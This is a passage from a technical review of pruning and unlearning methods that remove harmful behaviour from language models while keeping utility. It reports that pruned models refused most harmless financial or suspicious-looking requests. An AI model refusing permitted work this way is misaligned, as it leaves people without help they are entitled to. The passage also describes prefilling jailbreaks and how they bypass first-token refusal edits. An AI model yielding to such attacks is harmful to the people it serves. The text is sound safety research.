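Let $h_w$ be the fall in harmfulness when weight $w$ is removed, and $u_w$ the fall in utility. New reference sets change the engineer's estimates of $h_w$ and $u_w$ but not their true values. With perfect estimates, and ignoring interactions between weights, the engineer would remove weights in descending order of $h_w/u_w$. Overlap in the reference examples distorts the estimates and puts the weights in the wrong order. If the harmful behaviour and general ability share weights, removing the behaviour lowers utility even when the order is correct.

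### Why networks share weights

Ordinary training lowers the loss and has no term that keeps different functions in separate weights. A fraudulent email needs the same grammar, tone and layout as an honest one, so a network that has learned to write one can reuse most of the same weights for the other. Refusing also depends on general ability. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that a model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it.

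Another reason is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each feature is then a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron helps represent more than one feature. For example, two neurons could represent insults as (1, 0), sarcasm as (−0.5, 0.87) and sport as (−0.5, −0.87), three evenly spaced directions. Zeroing the second neuron to remove sarcasm would turn both sarcasm and sport into (−0.5, 0), so later layers could not distinguish them. Zeroing the first neuron would remove insults completely but also weaken the other two patterns.

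### What a trade-off curve reveals

Orgad and colleagues measured overlap by pruning each model at many settings and plotting harmfulness against accuracy on TriviaQA trivia questions. If a small group of weights supports mainly harmful answers, harmfulness drops steeply while accuracy hardly changes. If the same weights support both, the two fall roughly in proportion, giving a nearly straight line.

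A single curve can't show which kind of overlap caused the loss of utility. For example, two hypothetical models might each have two important weights, A and B. In the first model, removing A lowers harmfulness by 50 points and utility by 1, while removing B lowers them by 50 and 25. In the second, removing either weight lowers harmfulness by 50 points and utility by 25. If a poor target set ranks B first in the first model, removing the top-ranked weight has the same effect in both models. Better examples would help only in the first model, where they could move A to the top of the ranking.

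Separating the causes takes at least two curves, either from the same model with different examples or from different models with the same examples.

### Abilities that did not separate

If B-TAP could isolate any ability, a steep curve for harmful answers would mean little, so Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual recall instead. They computed target scores on the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, then pruned and tested as before. In all three main models, harmfulness under a jailbreak fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy.

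They conclude that factual recall relies on weights that many other abilities share. This is plausible, since a harmful answer needs facts and StrongREJECT gives higher scores for specific information. It is also consistent with their finding that the weights selected for harmful answers and for trivia hardly overlap. Set difference leaves out weights that rank high on ordinary instructions, so weights used for everything would be missing from both selections.

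The choice of examples may also have contributed to the straight line. The general set came from Alpaca, whose instructions include requests for facts, and the team does not mention filtering these out for this test. If they stayed in, the general set protected many of the weights most specific to factual recall, and B-TAP removed less specific ones instead. Repeating the test with a general set free of factual questions would show how much of the straight line comes from the model rather than the examples.

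The ability to recognise harmful requests was also hard to isolate in Llama. As Orgad and colleagues pruned more of the weights selected for it, recognition, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together. They report that in Qwen2.5-14B they could remove recognition while leaving other abilities largely intact, but average accuracy on six reasoning and reading tests fell from 66% to 51%.

The choice of target examples may explain that fall. The target prompts asked whether AdvBench requests were harmful, so the right answer was always "yes". After pruning, the Qwen model answered "no" to 99% of harmful requests and to all harmless ones. B-TAP may have removed weights that make the model say "yes" rather than weights it uses to recognise harm. At least one of the six tests, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions, so a bias towards "no" could lower its score. Adding harmless requests to the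 target set, with "no" as the answer, would distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Safety training and model size

Orgad and colleagues then compared models before and after safety training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they found while keeping the loss of TriviaQA accuracy within a fixed limit, where 0.05 means five percentage points. The single jailbreak is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and the model continues. The last column gives results for the stronger attack, which also disables refusals. The team tried this attack only on models trained to follow instructions. Refusals include answers that merely contain a warning.

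| Model | Harmfulness removed, one jailbreak, loss up to 0.05 | Refusals before and after that pruning | Harmfulness removed, refusals disabled, loss up to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.5% | 19% → 25% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2% | 35% → 59% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 93.5% | 48% → 79% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 87% → 99% | 96.6% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 18.3% | 23% → 13% | – |
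| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.5% | 40% → 83% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 37.1% | 33% → 8% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 46% → 96% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, preference training | 98.0% | 79% → 99% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 87% → 99% | 95.6% |

A base model has learned only to continue text. For the Llama base model, even a pruning budget of 0.20 raised the reduction only to 57.2%, so overly cautious pruning was not the whole problem. The Qwen base model is the exception, with a reduction of 93.5%. It already refused or gave warnings in nearly half of its responses, so Orgad and colleagues suspect that its original training text included safety examples.

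The OLMo models are more informative because their developers published checkpoints from successive stages of training. These stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Under one jailbreak, pruning after supervised fine-tuning seemed to work well mostly because the model refused more. With refusals disabled and twice the accuracy budget, the reduction was only 38.5%, compared with 94.1% after preference training.

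Orgad and colleagues therefore propose that safety training works in two steps. The model first learns to refuse, and pruning can strengthen that tendency. Later training then concentrates the weights that harmful answers depend on into a small group, which pruning can remove without much other damage. Mistral-7B-Instruct fits this account. It was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and disabling its refusals undid much of the gain from pruning.

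The comparison is evidence that the model changed, but it does not isolate the change. Later checkpoints have had more training of every kind, and the team says a controlled experiment is still needed. The target examples also differed between checkpoints because each model wrote its own harmful answers. For base models, the team supplied the first ten tokens from the instruction-trained version and let the base model write the rest. If preference training makes a model's answers more uniform in style, the later target sets would be more consistent and their scores less noisy. Scoring every checkpoint on one fixed set of answers would remove this difference.

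Separation also improved with model size. Among the Qwen2.5 instruction-trained models, Orgad and colleagues found no separation at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, pruning reduced harmfulness but also significantly reduced accuracy, and the models with 14 and 32 billion had the best curves. This may be because larger models have more neurons and so need less superposition. However, these curves come from prefilling alone, so some of the improvement could reflect stronger refusals.

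If these patterns hold more widely, the small OPT model from the toxicity experiments was a difficult case. Because it is small and has no safety training, it may share more weights between abusive and ordinary text than a large chat model does between harmful and ordinary answers.

### Refusals of harmless financial questions

TriviaQA accuracy does not detect damage to abilities close to the target behaviour. Orgad and colleagues looked for this damage in financial advice, because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, but should answer most others. They chose a few examples by hand and generated a larger set of harmless questions from them.

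| Model | Long answers | Answers with an apology | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 73.0% | 0% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0% → 45.9% | 0% → 0.5% |

The pruned Llama model refused most of the questions, while the Qwen models often apologised and then answered anyway. For a bank that uses Llama to answer customers, these refusals would be far more serious than losing four points of trivia accuracy.

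According to Orgad and colleagues, the refusals occur because safety training ties the weights behind harmful answers to the topics the model has learned to refuse, so removing those weights also affects answers to harmless questions on the same topics.

Another possible explanation is the makeup of the general set. Safety-related prompts had been filtered out, so it probably contained few or no questions that a cautious model might refuse. The target set consisted entirely of answers to requests that the model would normally refuse. A weight that makes the model more likely to answer a sensitive question would score high on the target set and low on instructions such as "write a poem about autumn". Set difference would then select that weight for removal, even if harmful answers could be prevented without removing it.

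An experiment could distinguish the explanations by adding harmless financial questions, with full answers, to the general set and changing no other examples. The engineer would then prune at a range of settings and plot harmfulness against refusals of new financial questions. If refusals fell to about their original rate while harmfulness stayed low, the missing examples had caused the extra refusals. If every setting that restored the answers also restored the harmful behaviour, the two would depend on shared weights, at least when weights are removed in this way.

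Such a test needs two controls. Adding the same number of cookery questions would show whether a larger general set is enough. Testing the model on harmless medical questions, without adding any to the general set, would show whether protection spreads to other sensitive topics or each topic needs its own examples.

### Changing the model while keeping the examples

The most direct evidence that overlap in the model causes damage comes from *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026). Unlearning means changing a trained model, usually by further training, so that it loses particular knowledge. The researchers kept the examples and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model.

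They trained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. In each block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. During part of the training, biology articles could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The share of training done this way ranged from 0% to 100% across the six models.

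By three measures of the models' activations, biology became more distinct from other subjects as this share rose. Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods without specifying which weights were reserved. They compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. In the most separated models, the loss on other subjects rose about four times less than in the ordinary model under two of the methods. Under the third, it rose about 1.3 times less, a difference small enough to be uncertain.

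Better examples cannot explain this result, because the examples were the same for every model. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training could have changed more than the overlap. The three methods retrain the weights, so the factor of four may not apply to pruning.

They also measured the damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were in neither of the sets used for unlearning. These subjects were damaged more than distant ones such as history, much as financial advice was in Llama. Under two of the methods, the more separated models again lost less. A subject missing from the general set can therefore be damaged by both causes at once, since it is unprotected and shares weights with the target.

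### Whether locating the weights helps

Even when a behaviour and general ability share few weights, an attribution method may miss the weights that store the behaviour. Researchers can rarely check this because they do not know where a trained model stores anything. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the storage location. They taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own random 5% of the weights used for storage. The details of three groups were to be forgotten and those of the other three kept.

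The score measures how well the changes made by each unlearning method matched the true location. A score of 0.5 means that a weight from the right location was no more likely to stand out than any other weight, and 1 means perfect separation. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method reached 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses well, which shows that a method can stop a model from producing information without finding where it is stored.

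A simple method given the true location reached 0.915. It also suppressed the addresses with at most a moderate loss of utility, and fewer of them came back when the team trained the model further. Accurate localisation can therefore help when the information is stored in separate weights. But Boglioni and colleagues did not test pruning by SNIP or LRP scores, and they note that ordinary models may not separate information this way.

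In preliminary tests, some methods were poor at making the model forget when the examples to forget and the examples to keep asked for the same kind of detail, such as an email address. The main tests therefore used different kinds of detail in each set. The addresses to forget and those to keep were stored in different weights, so shared storage was not the problem. But the questions in the two sets were alike, and the model may have used the same weights to process any request for an address.

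Other studies disagree about the value of localisation. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran controlled experiments and rejected the assumption that removing unwanted knowledge depends on changing the weights that an attribution method identifies. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that the results depend strongly on how one chooses the components to change.

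*CLUE* (2025) reports more favourable results on hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. Methods that first located the relevant neurons preserved other abilities much better than methods that could change the whole model. CLUE's own method also treats neurons that serve only the unwanted knowledge differently from those that support other abilities too, because treating them all alike risks removing too much or too little.

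These findings are compatible if localisation helps mainly by limiting how much of the model changes. Changing fewer weights tends to preserve more abilities, even when the chosen weights are not where the knowledge is stored. To show that location matters, an experiment needs a control that changes the same number of weights elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues included such controls for harmful answers, and changing the selected weights worked better than changing the control weights.

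### Evidence that safety and utility are entangled

If a model had a distinct group of safety weights, different safety datasets should lead to the same group. Li and colleagues tested this for the weights that support refusals, using ten sets of 128 examples. They measured agreement by dividing the number of weights selected with all ten sets by the number selected with at least one. Across four models and various cut-offs, this share was 0.28 to 0.46 with SNIP scores and 0.55 to 0.72 with Wanda scores. Ten random selections would have shared almost no weights, so the ten sets did lead to many of the same weights.

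But agreement fell to 0.15–0.26 with SNIP and 0.25–0.37 with Wanda when the team excluded weights that also ranked high on ordinary instructions. Excluding the same weights from every selection can lower agreement only if they are more common among the weights all ten datasets selected than among the rest, so the most consistently selected weights were disproportionately general. Wanda's higher agreement is therefore weak evidence that it finds safety weights more reliably than SNIP.

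The remaining selection depended on the examples. Among datasets on a single kind of harm, SNIP and Wanda selected more of the same weights for pairs that were more similar in meaning (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). Li and colleagues conclude that either no stable safety region exists or current methods cannot reliably find it. Their results concern which weights the scores select, and pruning a different selection could still have a similar effect.

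In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied combinations of weights instead of individual ones. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. If these directions were specific to safety, blocking changes along them might stop later fine-tuning from making the model harmful.

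They then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on maths problems or on harmful answers. Changes along the extracted directions improved maths more than changes along random ones, but they also increased harmfulness more. In another test, the training data were 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. Blocking changes along the extracted directions reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. It lowered accuracy more than blocking changes along random directions did, but it did not reduce harmfulness more.

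This seems to contradict B-TAP's results, but each direction spans a whole weight matrix, whereas B-TAP removes at most about one weight in 100,000. The largest changes made by safety training could well be general-purpose even if a few individual weights are not. The models Ponkshe and colleagues used also had at most about 7 billion weights, and B-TAP, too, separated behaviour from general ability poorly in the smaller Qwen models.

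### Splitting weights into finer parts

A single weight is the smallest number an engineer can set to zero, but it may still combine several functions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to divide it further. They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\,\top}$$

Each subcomponent responds to one pattern of inputs, given by $\vec{V}_c$, and adds one pattern to the outputs, given by $\vec{U}_c$. Suppose a weight of 0.5 consists of 0.3 from a subcomponent that produces insults and 0.2 from one that handles ordinary conversation. Pruning the weight removes both contributions, whereas removing the first subcomponent leaves a weight of 0.2. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate features that share neurons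 through superposition.

Many sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the subcomponents to meet further conditions. On any given text, the model should need as few of them as possible, and removing any combination of the others should barely change its output. During training, the researchers search automatically for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, to guard against subcomponents that work only because their errors cancel out.

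The team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. In the attention layers, the subcomponents typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a head is often the wrong unit to remove. As a proof of concept, they edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

They have not shown that removing subcomponents gives a better trade-off for harmful answers, and Llama-3.1-8B is about 120 times larger than their model. The method also depends on examples, because the training text determines which subcomponents the model seems to need, and an engineer would have to use a target set to decide which to remove. A fair comparison would prune single weights and subcomponents from the same model with the same reference sets. If pruning subcomponents gave a steeper curve, some of the apparent overlap in the model would have come from the choice of unit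 to prune.

Developers could also reduce overlap during training by directing unwanted material into reserved weights, as Wybitul and colleagues did with biology. Boglioni and colleagues suggest doing this for sensitive personal data. The method requires developers to label the material before the model learns it, which is easier for biology articles or phone numbers than for a behaviour such as giving subtly bad advice.

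## Methods for building a behaviour-specific reference set

An engineer can improve the comparison by choosing harmless examples that are more like the harmful ones or that cover more of what the model must keep. They can also choose harmful examples that show the behaviour and little else. Researchers have tried only some of these ideas with pruning. Much of the evidence comes from papers on unlearning, which call the examples of what to remove a forget set and the examples of what to keep a retain set.

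### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, each harmful example has a harmless twin. If the twin draws on grammar, format and length to the same degree, subtracting its score removes the shared part $g_k$ and leaves the behaviour part $b_k$. Suppose every insult in the earlier four-component example gets a twin, a friendly remark of the same length and tone:

| Component | Score on insults | Score on harmless twins | Difference |
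|---|---|---|---|
| A (conversational English) | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| B (slurs) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| C (a little of everything) | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| D (formal prose) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

With the original general set, subtraction ranked A second for removal. Now only B stands out, so it is much clearer where to stop.

Pairing also reduces noise. If the scores on each side have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the scores of two twins have a correlation of $\rho$, the average difference over $n$ pairs has a standard error of

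$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 8$ and 64 unrelated pairs, the standard error of the mean score difference is 1.4. With 64 pairs of twins whose scores have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.45, which would take 640 unrelated pairs to match. The error is smaller because a component that responds strongly to long sentences, for example, does so for both twins, and the effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

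Writing harmless counterparts to the harmful requests is the hard part. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) used a version of AdvBench in which a language model had replaced a few keywords in each request. A request for a tutorial on making a bomb became a request for one on making a book, and a script to "exploit" software vulnerabilities became a script to "identify" them.

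The software pair keeps the subject and changes the purpose, while the bomb pair keeps the form of the request and changes the subject. In the bomb pair, a component that stores facts about explosives would therefore score high only on the harmful request, even if it is also necessary for answering questions about mining or fireworks. Giving each harmful request two harmless counterparts, one with the same form and one with the same subject, would help separate the effects of subject and purpose.

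Instead of pruning, Ganguli and Moraffah ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activations of one part with those from the matching harmless prompt, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards the harmless prompt's. Replacing the activations of MLPs in late layers caused the largest shifts. But a shift may reflect the harmless prompt's subject rather than its harmlessness. In the bomb and book example, replacing one late layer's activations changed the most probable next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word looks like the start of a refusal or an answer. They then steered activations in the late layers towards the harmless side, which improved the model's defence by only about 4%.

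### Scoring the choice between refusing and complying

Eswar and colleagues combined matched pairs with pruning. After testing which rows a model can do without, they used the same kind of pruning to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often. For each kind of harm, they took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from the CAST dataset.

Instead of the loss on an answer, they scored a margin between refusing and complying. One list contains the first tokens of phrases such as "I must decline", and the other contains the first tokens of phrases such as "Sure". The margin is the average logit of the refusal tokens minus the average logit of the compliance tokens, measured at the end of the prompt:

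$$m(x) = \bar{z}_{\text{refuse}}(x) - \bar{z}_{\text{comply}}(x)$$

Here $\bar{z}_{\text{refuse}}(x)$ and $\bar{z}_{\text{comply}}(x)$ are the average logits of the two lists after prompt $x$. Elsewhere, the paper uses the highest logit from each list instead. An attribution method then gives each row a signed score for its contribution to the margin. A negative score means the row pushes the model towards complying.

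For each row, Eswar and colleagues average the size of the negative scores over the harmful prompts, and again over the harmless twins. They convert each average to a rank within its layer, from 0 to 1, and combine the ranks:

$$S_i = r(I_i^{\text{harmful}}) - r(I_i^{\text{harmless}}) - \lambda\, r(L_i)$$

$I_i$ is the average push towards complying, $L_i$ is the row's importance for predicting Wikipedia text, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect general language ability. The method sets the rows with the highest $S_i$ to zero. It subtracts ranks rather than raw scores because the raw scores are on different scales.

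The Wikipedia term is needed because the pairs cover only a narrow range of text. When the team zeroed 2% of the rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B to make it refuse more hateful requests, raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered perplexity from 21 to 13 and increased refusals from 70% to 81%. Matched pairs therefore worked best when combined with a general set.

### Results on five kinds of harm

Eswar and colleagues tested four chat models on five kinds of harm. They tried LRP, integrated gradients and random rows on every model, and two further methods on LLaMA-3.1-8B, for 70 combinations in total. Of these, 25 were baselines that used random rows or mean activation. The table gives the LRP results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The control zeroes the same number of rows in each layer but picks them at random. The "suspicious" prompts come from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

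| Kind of harm | Rows zeroed | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused, control | Harmless twins refused | Suspicious harmless prompts refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 82.4% | 27.4% | 0.4% | 78% | 29.2% |
| Crime | 2% | 90.8% | 26.4% | 0.8% | 88% | 18.8% |
| Adult content | 1% | 48.6% | 4.3% | 0.8% | 68% | 22.7% |
| Medical | 10% | 74.2% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 62% | 0% |
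| Legal | 10% | 48.0% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 68% | 0% |

Before pruning, the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts ranged from 2.4% in the legal category to 48.8% in the hate category. The model refused about 30% of the suspicious prompts and solved 51% of the maths problems.

For hate and crime, refusals of harmful prompts rose far above the control. The model hardly ever refused a harmless twin, but it refused most of the suspicious prompts. The contrast was even sharper on Qwen3-8B, where the edit for crime raised refusals from 36% to 97% on harmful prompts and from 60% to 100% on suspicious ones.

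The harmless twins were thus a poor guide to false refusals. They came from the same dataset as the scoring pairs, and a request written to differ from a harmful one may be easy to recognise as harmless. A request that mentions weapons or drugs for a good reason is harder to classify. If the twins used for scoring rarely mention such subjects, the score can't distinguish components that respond to a dangerous subject from ones that respond to a dangerous request. Adding suspicious but harmless prompts to the harmless side would test this explanation.

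The edits for hate and crime also lowered maths accuracy by 22 to 32 points, although they raised perplexity by only two to four points. Choosing the rows carefully still helped, because zeroing a random 0.5% of rows lowered maths accuracy to 1%.

For medical and legal requests, the edit broke the model. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 68% to about 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and perplexity rose to between 40 and 50. The large gap to the control is weak evidence here because zeroing a random 10% of rows had destroyed the base version of this model, so the control may have been unable to write a refusal. Hate and crime requests provide a better test, since only 2% of rows were zeroed and the control still refused about a quarter of harmful prompts.

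Eswar and colleagues could have predicted the failures from the scores. They counted the rows whose ranks on the harmful and harmless prompts differed by more than half the scale. With LRP, the share was 5.8% for hate, but only 2.4% for medical requests and 1.9% for legal requests. Matched pairs can only isolate a difference that the model already makes. The legal share may be low because the original model rarely refused legal requests, so it responded to both prompts in a pair in nearly the same way.

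The refusal rates are somewhat optimistic. For each combination, the team tried about 36 settings and reported the one with the most refusals among those where perplexity was at most 100 and the model refused at most 10% of the harmless twins. They appear to have chosen it using the same test prompts as for the final figures. Neighbouring settings gave refusal rates up to 10 to 20 points lower, which would still leave the rates for hate and crime well above the control.

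### Different rows, similar refusals

LRP and integrated gradients both increased refusals but selected largely different rows. For every model and kind of harm, of the rows in the top 1% for at least one method, 3% to 6% were in the top 1% for both, compared with about 0.5% when LRP was paired with a random selection. Integrated gradients gave more refusals in nine of ten cases on the two smaller Llama models, while the two methods split the cases evenly on the larger models.

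A model can therefore have several sets of training rows whose removal makes it refuse. Finding any one of these sets is enough to add refusals. Removing an ability could be harder, because a model that can write malware in several ways may keep doing so after losing the rows that taught it one of those ways.

The harm category of the reference pairs also affects which rows are selected. On Qwen3-8B, the top rows for hate and crime overlapped by 45%, and those for medical and legal requests by 29%. The overlap was at most 13% when a hate or crime selection was compared with a medical or legal one. Reference pairs about hate and crime would therefore miss many of the rows selected for medical requests.

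These experiments added refusals and did not try to remove the ability to write harmful answers. The margin concerns only the first token of the response, so an attacker who supplies the opening words of an answer would probably bypass the choice that the edit changed. The classifier that counted refusals also responds to typical refusal phrases, so a model that opened with an apology and then complied might have counted as safe. Refusals carried over to SorryBench, a separate set of requests, where the edited LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 94% of hateful requests and 86% of criminal ones, although the same classifier judged those responses.

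### Harmless near neighbours in the general set

Near neighbours are harmless examples that resemble the target behaviour but are not twins of particular examples of it. For a model that should stop giving advice on insider trading, they would include ordinary questions about shares, like the harmless financial questions that Llama refused after pruning. They go into the general set, where they protect abilities that everyday instructions do not require.

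The idea is established in unlearning. For each person a model should forget, *Opt-Out* (2024) added ten well-known people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from that person's page. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) compared kinds of neighbours and found that questions with the same sentence structure as the target questions suffered most during unlearning. Using such questions as the general set protected them, and protected other kinds of questions at least about as well. Sentence structure may matter more than subject, which is a reason to match the wording of harmful and harmless examples even when exact pairs are unavailable.

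*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when close neighbours are missing. Llama-3.2-3B was trained to forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster with six unlearning methods. The simpler of the study's two general sets contained questions on related topics, but none about the space shuttle Challenger apart from the disaster. The original model answered 44% of such questions correctly, including one about when the shuttle first flew. After unlearning, its accuracy on them fell to 0% with four methods, and to 12% and 16% with the other two. Accuracy on general knowledge stayed within two percentage points of the original 86% with five of the six methods, so a test of general knowledge would have missed almost all the damage.

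Five of the six unlearned models also failed a simple question about the word "Challenger". Asked which letter is the first to appear twice in it, they gave wrong or meaningless answers, while the original model correctly answered "L". The word had appeared only in the target set, so the models had learned to treat it as a sign of forbidden material.

The more detailed training set, SUITE, adds general knowledge and three kinds of question: questions about the shuttle itself, questions with the same form but a different subject ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?"), and questions that use the same words in a different context, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep. In the table, a fact counts as still known if the model correctly answers any test question about it.

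| Unlearning method | Target facts still known, simpler → detailed set | Other questions answered correctly, simpler → detailed set |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16% → 4% | 23.8% → 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% → 0% | 45.7% → 49.1% |
| NPO | 96% → 12% | 40.8% → 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% → 36% | 39.5% → 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% → 100% | 46.9% → 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% → 0% | 47.1% → 50.5% |

The original model answered 51.1% of the other questions correctly. Five of the six methods came closer to this figure with the detailed set, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of neighbours because SUITE also improves the target set. It adds questions that give the fact and ask for the event, and these added questions probably explain much of the better forgetting.

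Gains have been smaller in experiments that change only the general set. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing Wikipedia text with neighbours of the target raised the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.564 to 0.584 with one unlearning method and from 0.603 to 0.616 with another. The forgetting scores changed by less than 0.01.

### How close the neighbours should be

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2025) compared two kinds of neighbours for 20 little-known people whom a model should forget. Direct neighbours are things linked to the person, such as Florence for the historian Benedetto Varchi, who was born there, while indirect neighbours are people in the same profession. Indirect neighbours preserved utility better with all three unlearning methods tested, but two of the methods made the model forget more with direct neighbours.

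With gradient difference, which raises the loss on the target set and lowers it on the general set, using direct neighbours left utility below 0.20 for ten of the 20 people, compared with an average of 0.73 before unlearning. However, there were 1,144 questions about indirect neighbours and only 364 about direct ones, so part of the difference between the two may come from the amount of data. Bushipaka and colleagues recommend using several kinds of neighbours, but their mixture was not better overall than the best single kind.

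Neighbouring examples can also be too similar to the target. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) studied image classifiers that had to forget one type of image, such as bees, but not similar ones, such as other insects. Its method first removes the target while maintaining performance on unrelated images, and deals with similar images later. Protecting the similar images from the start weakened forgetting, and the model still recognised 7.13% of the target images used in training.

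*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compared general examples close to the target with examples typical of everything the model should keep. Typical examples could preserve broad utility but helped less to separate the target from its neighbours. Choosing examples that were both close and typical gave the same overall score as choosing for closeness alone (0.62), but the model forgot the target less well.

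A reference set may not need many distinct examples of ordinary text. *RA²* (2026) reduced its general set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. MMLU accuracy was 56.6% with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25, with no steady decline in between. This result may not hold for pruning, because counting the same passage twice adds nothing to attribution scores. Still, it suggests that collecting neighbours is a better use of effort than collecting more general text.

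Averaging scores across the general set also causes a problem for pruning, because it can hide components that matter for only one kind of harmless text. Suppose a component scores 0.8 on harmless financial questions and 0 on everything else. If those questions make up 5% of the general set, its average is 0.04, below the 0.05 of the component that mostly produces slurs, so set difference would probably leave it unprotected. The engineer could instead rank the components separately for each kind of harmless text and protect those near the top of any list. The protected list would then be longer and might include some components that contribute to the harmful behaviour.

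### Choosing the target examples by measurement

Selecting the examples in the target set also helps. In work on pruning, Hatefi and colleagues used a toxicity threshold, and Si and colleagues used clusters. A threshold controls how strongly the examples show the behaviour, but not what else they have in common.

*UPCORE* (2025) instead removes unusual examples from the target set before unlearning. It does this because there is a strong link between how much the model's internal activations vary across the target examples and how much its other abilities suffer. It finds the unusual examples with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random. Examples that end up alone after a few splits differ from most of the others, so the method drops them. The model can still forget the dropped examples, because unlearning usually affects material similar to what it trains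 on.

An unusual example can pull the average towards components that have little to do with the behaviour. Very small clusters of responses seem to have caused a similar problem for Si and colleagues. But an outlier may be the only example of a rare form of the behaviour, and if it is removed, pruning might not generalise to that form as unlearning does. For example, if 95 prompts contain swearing and five contain polite contempt, removing outliers could leave only swearing in the target set.

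*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) widens the target set instead. A model may still be able to work out a forgotten fact from related ones, so the wider set includes supporting facts that lead to the target. Both target sets in the comparison had 236 examples, to rule out a simple effect of size. With all five unlearning methods tested on Qwen3.5-27B, the wider set improved forgetting, by 0.033 to 0.167 on the paper's scale, but lowered utility on nearby knowledge. With the method that gained most, forgetting rose from 0.716 to 0.883 and nearby utility fell from 0.924 to 0.891. With plain gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the target set, forgetting rose by only 0.055 and nearby utility fell from 0.857 to 0.745.

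*UPCORE* and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* recommend opposite changes to the reference set. The choice between them depends on whether the engineer worries more about the model losing abilities or about parts of the behaviour surviving. For harmful answers, an engineer could start with a compact set, prune the model, and test it on kinds of harm that the set leaves out. The engineer then needs to expand the set only for the kinds of harm where the behaviour survives.

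Varying the form of the target examples could help without narrowing their content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* rewrites the target questions with different sentence structures before unlearning. This made forgotten material less likely to return after later training on harmless data and eased the trade-off between unlearning and utility. Such rewriting should also reduce how much any single format contributes to an attribution score. If the share of harmful answers that are numbered lists drops from all to a tenth, the average score of a component that only numbers lists falls to about a tenth of its previous value.

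An engineer can also select tokens within each example. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) weight the tokens to be forgotten by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy tends to be higher for words that carry information than for words that serve only a grammatical function. Their method made forgetting more effective and preserved utility better than earlier token-level methods. For pruning, a similar weighting could reduce the influence of grammar on the target scores. But harmless tokens, such as a person's name or the first word of a new sentence, can have equally high entropy.

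### Learning the scores instead of averaging them

The methods so far change the examples but still average a fixed score over them. Arora and colleagues instead train the scores directly, by testing which components matter when many of them change together. Their experiment on weights compares a chat model with the base model from which it was trained, and looks for the rows that make the chat model refuse. It uses a mask value $\alpha_i$ for each row $i$:

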